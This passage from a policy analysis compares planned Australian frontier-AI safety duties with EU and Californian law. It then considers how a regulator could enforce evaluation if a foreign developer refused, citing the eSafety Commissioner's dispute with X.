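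| Outside evaluation | The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Companies must allow it |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Rapidly" |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | None announced |
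| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation | "Significant" |

Australia's outline is closer to the European law on evaluation and to the Californian law on the power to withdraw a model. California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. Australia could adopt both provisions without making companies prepare different paperwork.

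The European Union also requires developers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU. Neither the government's outline nor the 2024 guardrails contain such a requirement, although adding one would be one of the easiest improvements.

### How industry responded

OpenAI said it was studying the recommendations and would work with the government on drafting the legislation, according to So. It had already supported mandatory incident reporting, so its harder choices will come when officials propose how to define an incident and how large the penalties should be.

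Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thought the standards would improve security. But she argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain by attracting model training, and she called copyright licensing the first barrier to that. She overstates this, because a company can report incidents and open its models to evaluators wherever it trains them. Her argument is more convincing on enforcement, because a company with a data centre in Australia has more to lose there.

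### If a foreign developer refuses an evaluation

Suppose the duties become law, and a Californian company earns A$300 million a year from Australian customers. In 2028, the regulator asks the company to let an outside team test its next model, without safeguards, before release. The company refuses because it considers the model too sensitive to share.

The government has not yet made clear whether the duty covers unreleased models, so the regulator would first have to show that it does. If the duty covers only products on sale, the company could lawfully refuse until the model is released. If it covers the company's wider conduct, the regulator could issue a formal order and then ask a court for a penalty.

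The eSafety Commissioner's dispute with X, formerly Twitter, shows how slow this can be. In 2023, the commissioner asked Twitter how it dealt with child abuse material, and later fined X A$610,500 for an inadequate response. X argued that it didn't have to answer because Twitter had ceased to exist in a merger. X lost, but its appeal lasted until July 2025, and a frontier model may be obsolete in less time than that.

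Collecting the money could also be difficult, because American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. The regulator could pursue assets in Australia, such as the bank account of a local subsidiary. Even then, the company might rather pay A$50 million once than open its model to outsiders.

A ban on sales would put more pressure on the company. Losing all its Australian revenue would cost it A$25 million a month, so the ban would cost more than the fine after two months. The loss would be smaller if customers could keep using the older model. The regulator would also need to bind the cloud companies that resell the model to Australian businesses, and some people would get around the ban by disguising their location. An Australian court would be unlikely to ban the model worldwide. In 2024, the Federal Court refused to extend an order that made X hide a video of a stabbing from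 users everywhere.

The ban would hurt Australian customers too, and it would not make the country safe from the model. Someone overseas could still use it to attack a hospital in Melbourne, but the hospital's security staff could no longer use it for defence. If the company left Australia, it might also stop reporting incidents to the regulator. A refusal would therefore put pressure on the government as well as the company, since ministers would have to defend the loss of a popular product over a risk that nobody had been allowed to measure.

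The case would be harder still if the company refused on the US government's instructions. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to refuse British testers. A larger Australian fine would only punish the company for obeying its own government. The regulator would do better to accept American or British test results in place of its own, if those governments agreed to share them.

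A developer with no Australian revenue would lose nothing by refusing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models. It is now seeking evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A convention that guaranteed its members' testers access to new models could do more for Australia than any penalty in the bill, but it would need the agreement of the United States and China.
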